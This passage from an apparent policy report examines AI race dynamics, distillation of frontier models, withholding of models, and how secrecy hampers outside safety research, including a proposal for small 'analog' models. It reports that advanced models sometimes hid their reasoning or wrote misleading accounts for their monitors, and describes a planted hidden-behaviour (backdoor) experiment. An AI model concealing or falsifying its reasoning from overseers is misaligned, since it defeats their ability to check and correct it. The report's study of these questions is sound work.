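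In later models, the race takes place over many steps. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that follow safety procedures spend resources on them and move more slowly, while teams that skip them risk a setback to themselves. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had 338 people play a similar game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback at the end.

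The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. In further analysis, players were more likely to take an unsafe step after their opponent had taken one, and tended to take fewer unsafe steps when they were ahead. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. If developers behave like these players, a company that catches up by copying would become more careful, while the company it catches would become less careful.

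A shorter lead also gives everyone else less time to prepare. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On a broader set of tests, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. These delays can be valuable. Security teams with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software in the roughly five months before GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone. It is unknown how much of the shrinking gap is due to copying.

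### Keeping the strongest models inside

Developers have started to withhold some models, mainly because they fear misuse. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to trusted security teams, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say the aim was to give defenders a head start before criminals had anything comparable. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

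Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November 2026 many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some employees wanted to go further and stop training new ones altogether. Researchers said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. These fears would be just as serious if models could not be copied.

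Fear of copying could lead to some of the same decisions. Mills reports the idea of keeping the best models inside the company and giving outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. That would also leave distillers with fewer raw answers to train on, so the arrangement alone wouldn't be enough to identify the developer's motive. Its choice of customers would be better evidence, because a developer worried about misuse could safely admit a well-run competitor, which a developer worried about copying would turn away first. Project Glasswing chose its members for their security work, which is consistent with a fear of misuse.

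The two fears can also reinforce each other. If an unprotected copy is likely to appear within months, the original's safeguards do less good, and withholding the model becomes more attractive. Even so, developers have visibly responded to copying mostly by hiding their models' reasoning and restricting accounts. There is little evidence that they have withheld a whole model because of it.

An unreleased model can still do damage. Mills reports that such models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. Anthropic told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

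Outsiders find it much harder to check a model they can't use. The British and American institutes published their assessment of K3 a week after its release. With an internal model, they would depend on the developer to tell them it existed and give them access. Governments can sometimes get such access, and CAISI tested Mythos Preview while it was restricted. University researchers and customers usually can't, so fewer people would look for faults, and few could check what the company or the government reported.

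### What secrecy costs outside researchers

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research. Defences against copying add to the problem because distillers and safety researchers send many of the same requests. The Frontier Model Forum lists several methods of distillation, such as asking a model to explain its reasoning, criticise somebody else's, or grade an answer and justify the grade. It acknowledges that each also has harmless uses. A researcher checking whether a model's stated reasoning matches its behaviour may need to ask thousands of such questions.

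Hidden reasoning makes deception especially hard to study. If a model writes a cover story for its monitors, an outsider who sees only a summary of its reasoning can't tell whether the model misled them or the summary left something out.

Blocked requests also make a model's abilities harder to measure. An evaluator who gets a refusal learns that the safeguard works, but not what the model could do without it. UK AISI and CAISI therefore measured American models' hacking abilities with the outer safeguards switched off. Researchers with ordinary accounts can't switch them off, so several organisations were unable to evaluate Fable 5 fully.

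Nobody appears to have measured how much safety research these restrictions prevent. Open-weight models make up for some of the lost research, since researchers can examine their internal workings and run any test they like. UK AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights. If copying improves open models, it gives researchers better models to study. But a flaw in Claude may not show up in Kimi, even if Kimi was trained on Claude's answers.

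Developers could give vetted safety researchers full reasoning traces and exempt them from the blocks if the researchers verify their identities and agree to have their activity recorded. Existing programmes for security teams show that this is practical. Ideally, someone other than the developer would choose the researchers, because a company has little reason to admit its harshest critics.

In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025), Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues at the AI company Martian propose a remedy open to everyone. Any developer that released a frontier model would have to publish a small version of it within one to three months. This version would be trained on the same data, distilled from the large model, and have 0.5 to 5% as many weights. Researchers would develop safety methods on the small model and then apply them to the large one.

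The proposal depends on whether such methods carry over to larger models. In one experiment it cites, researchers planted a hidden behaviour in a model with half a billion weights and found a change to the model's internal activity that suppressed the behaviour. They adapted the change to two larger models, where it cut the behaviour from nearly 100% of triggered cases to under 5%. This is encouraging, but the largest of these models had 3 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has more than 900 times as many.

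Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that a small model with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759, which looks too low. They allow 5,700 hours of chip time for the initial training. That is enough for about 170 billion tokens at the chip speed assumed earlier for fine-tuning K3, whereas DeepSeek's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion. Training on the same data as a model like DeepSeek's would cost about $6 million at the same hourly price, which a frontier developer could still easily afford.

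A more serious objection is that a rival could download the small model and use it as a free teacher, with access to all its probabilities. Upadhyay and colleagues would require developers to check beforehand that the small model doesn't help anyone extract the large one's capabilities, and they expect it to be too weak to replace the original. The models distilled from R1 cast doubt on that expectation. The largest was 4.8% of R1's size, within the proposed limit, yet came close to R1's score on AIME. The smallest was 0.2% of R1's size and kept most of R1's score on MATH, though not on AIME. A smaller model would help rivals less, but researchers would also learn less from it about the hardest things the large model can do.
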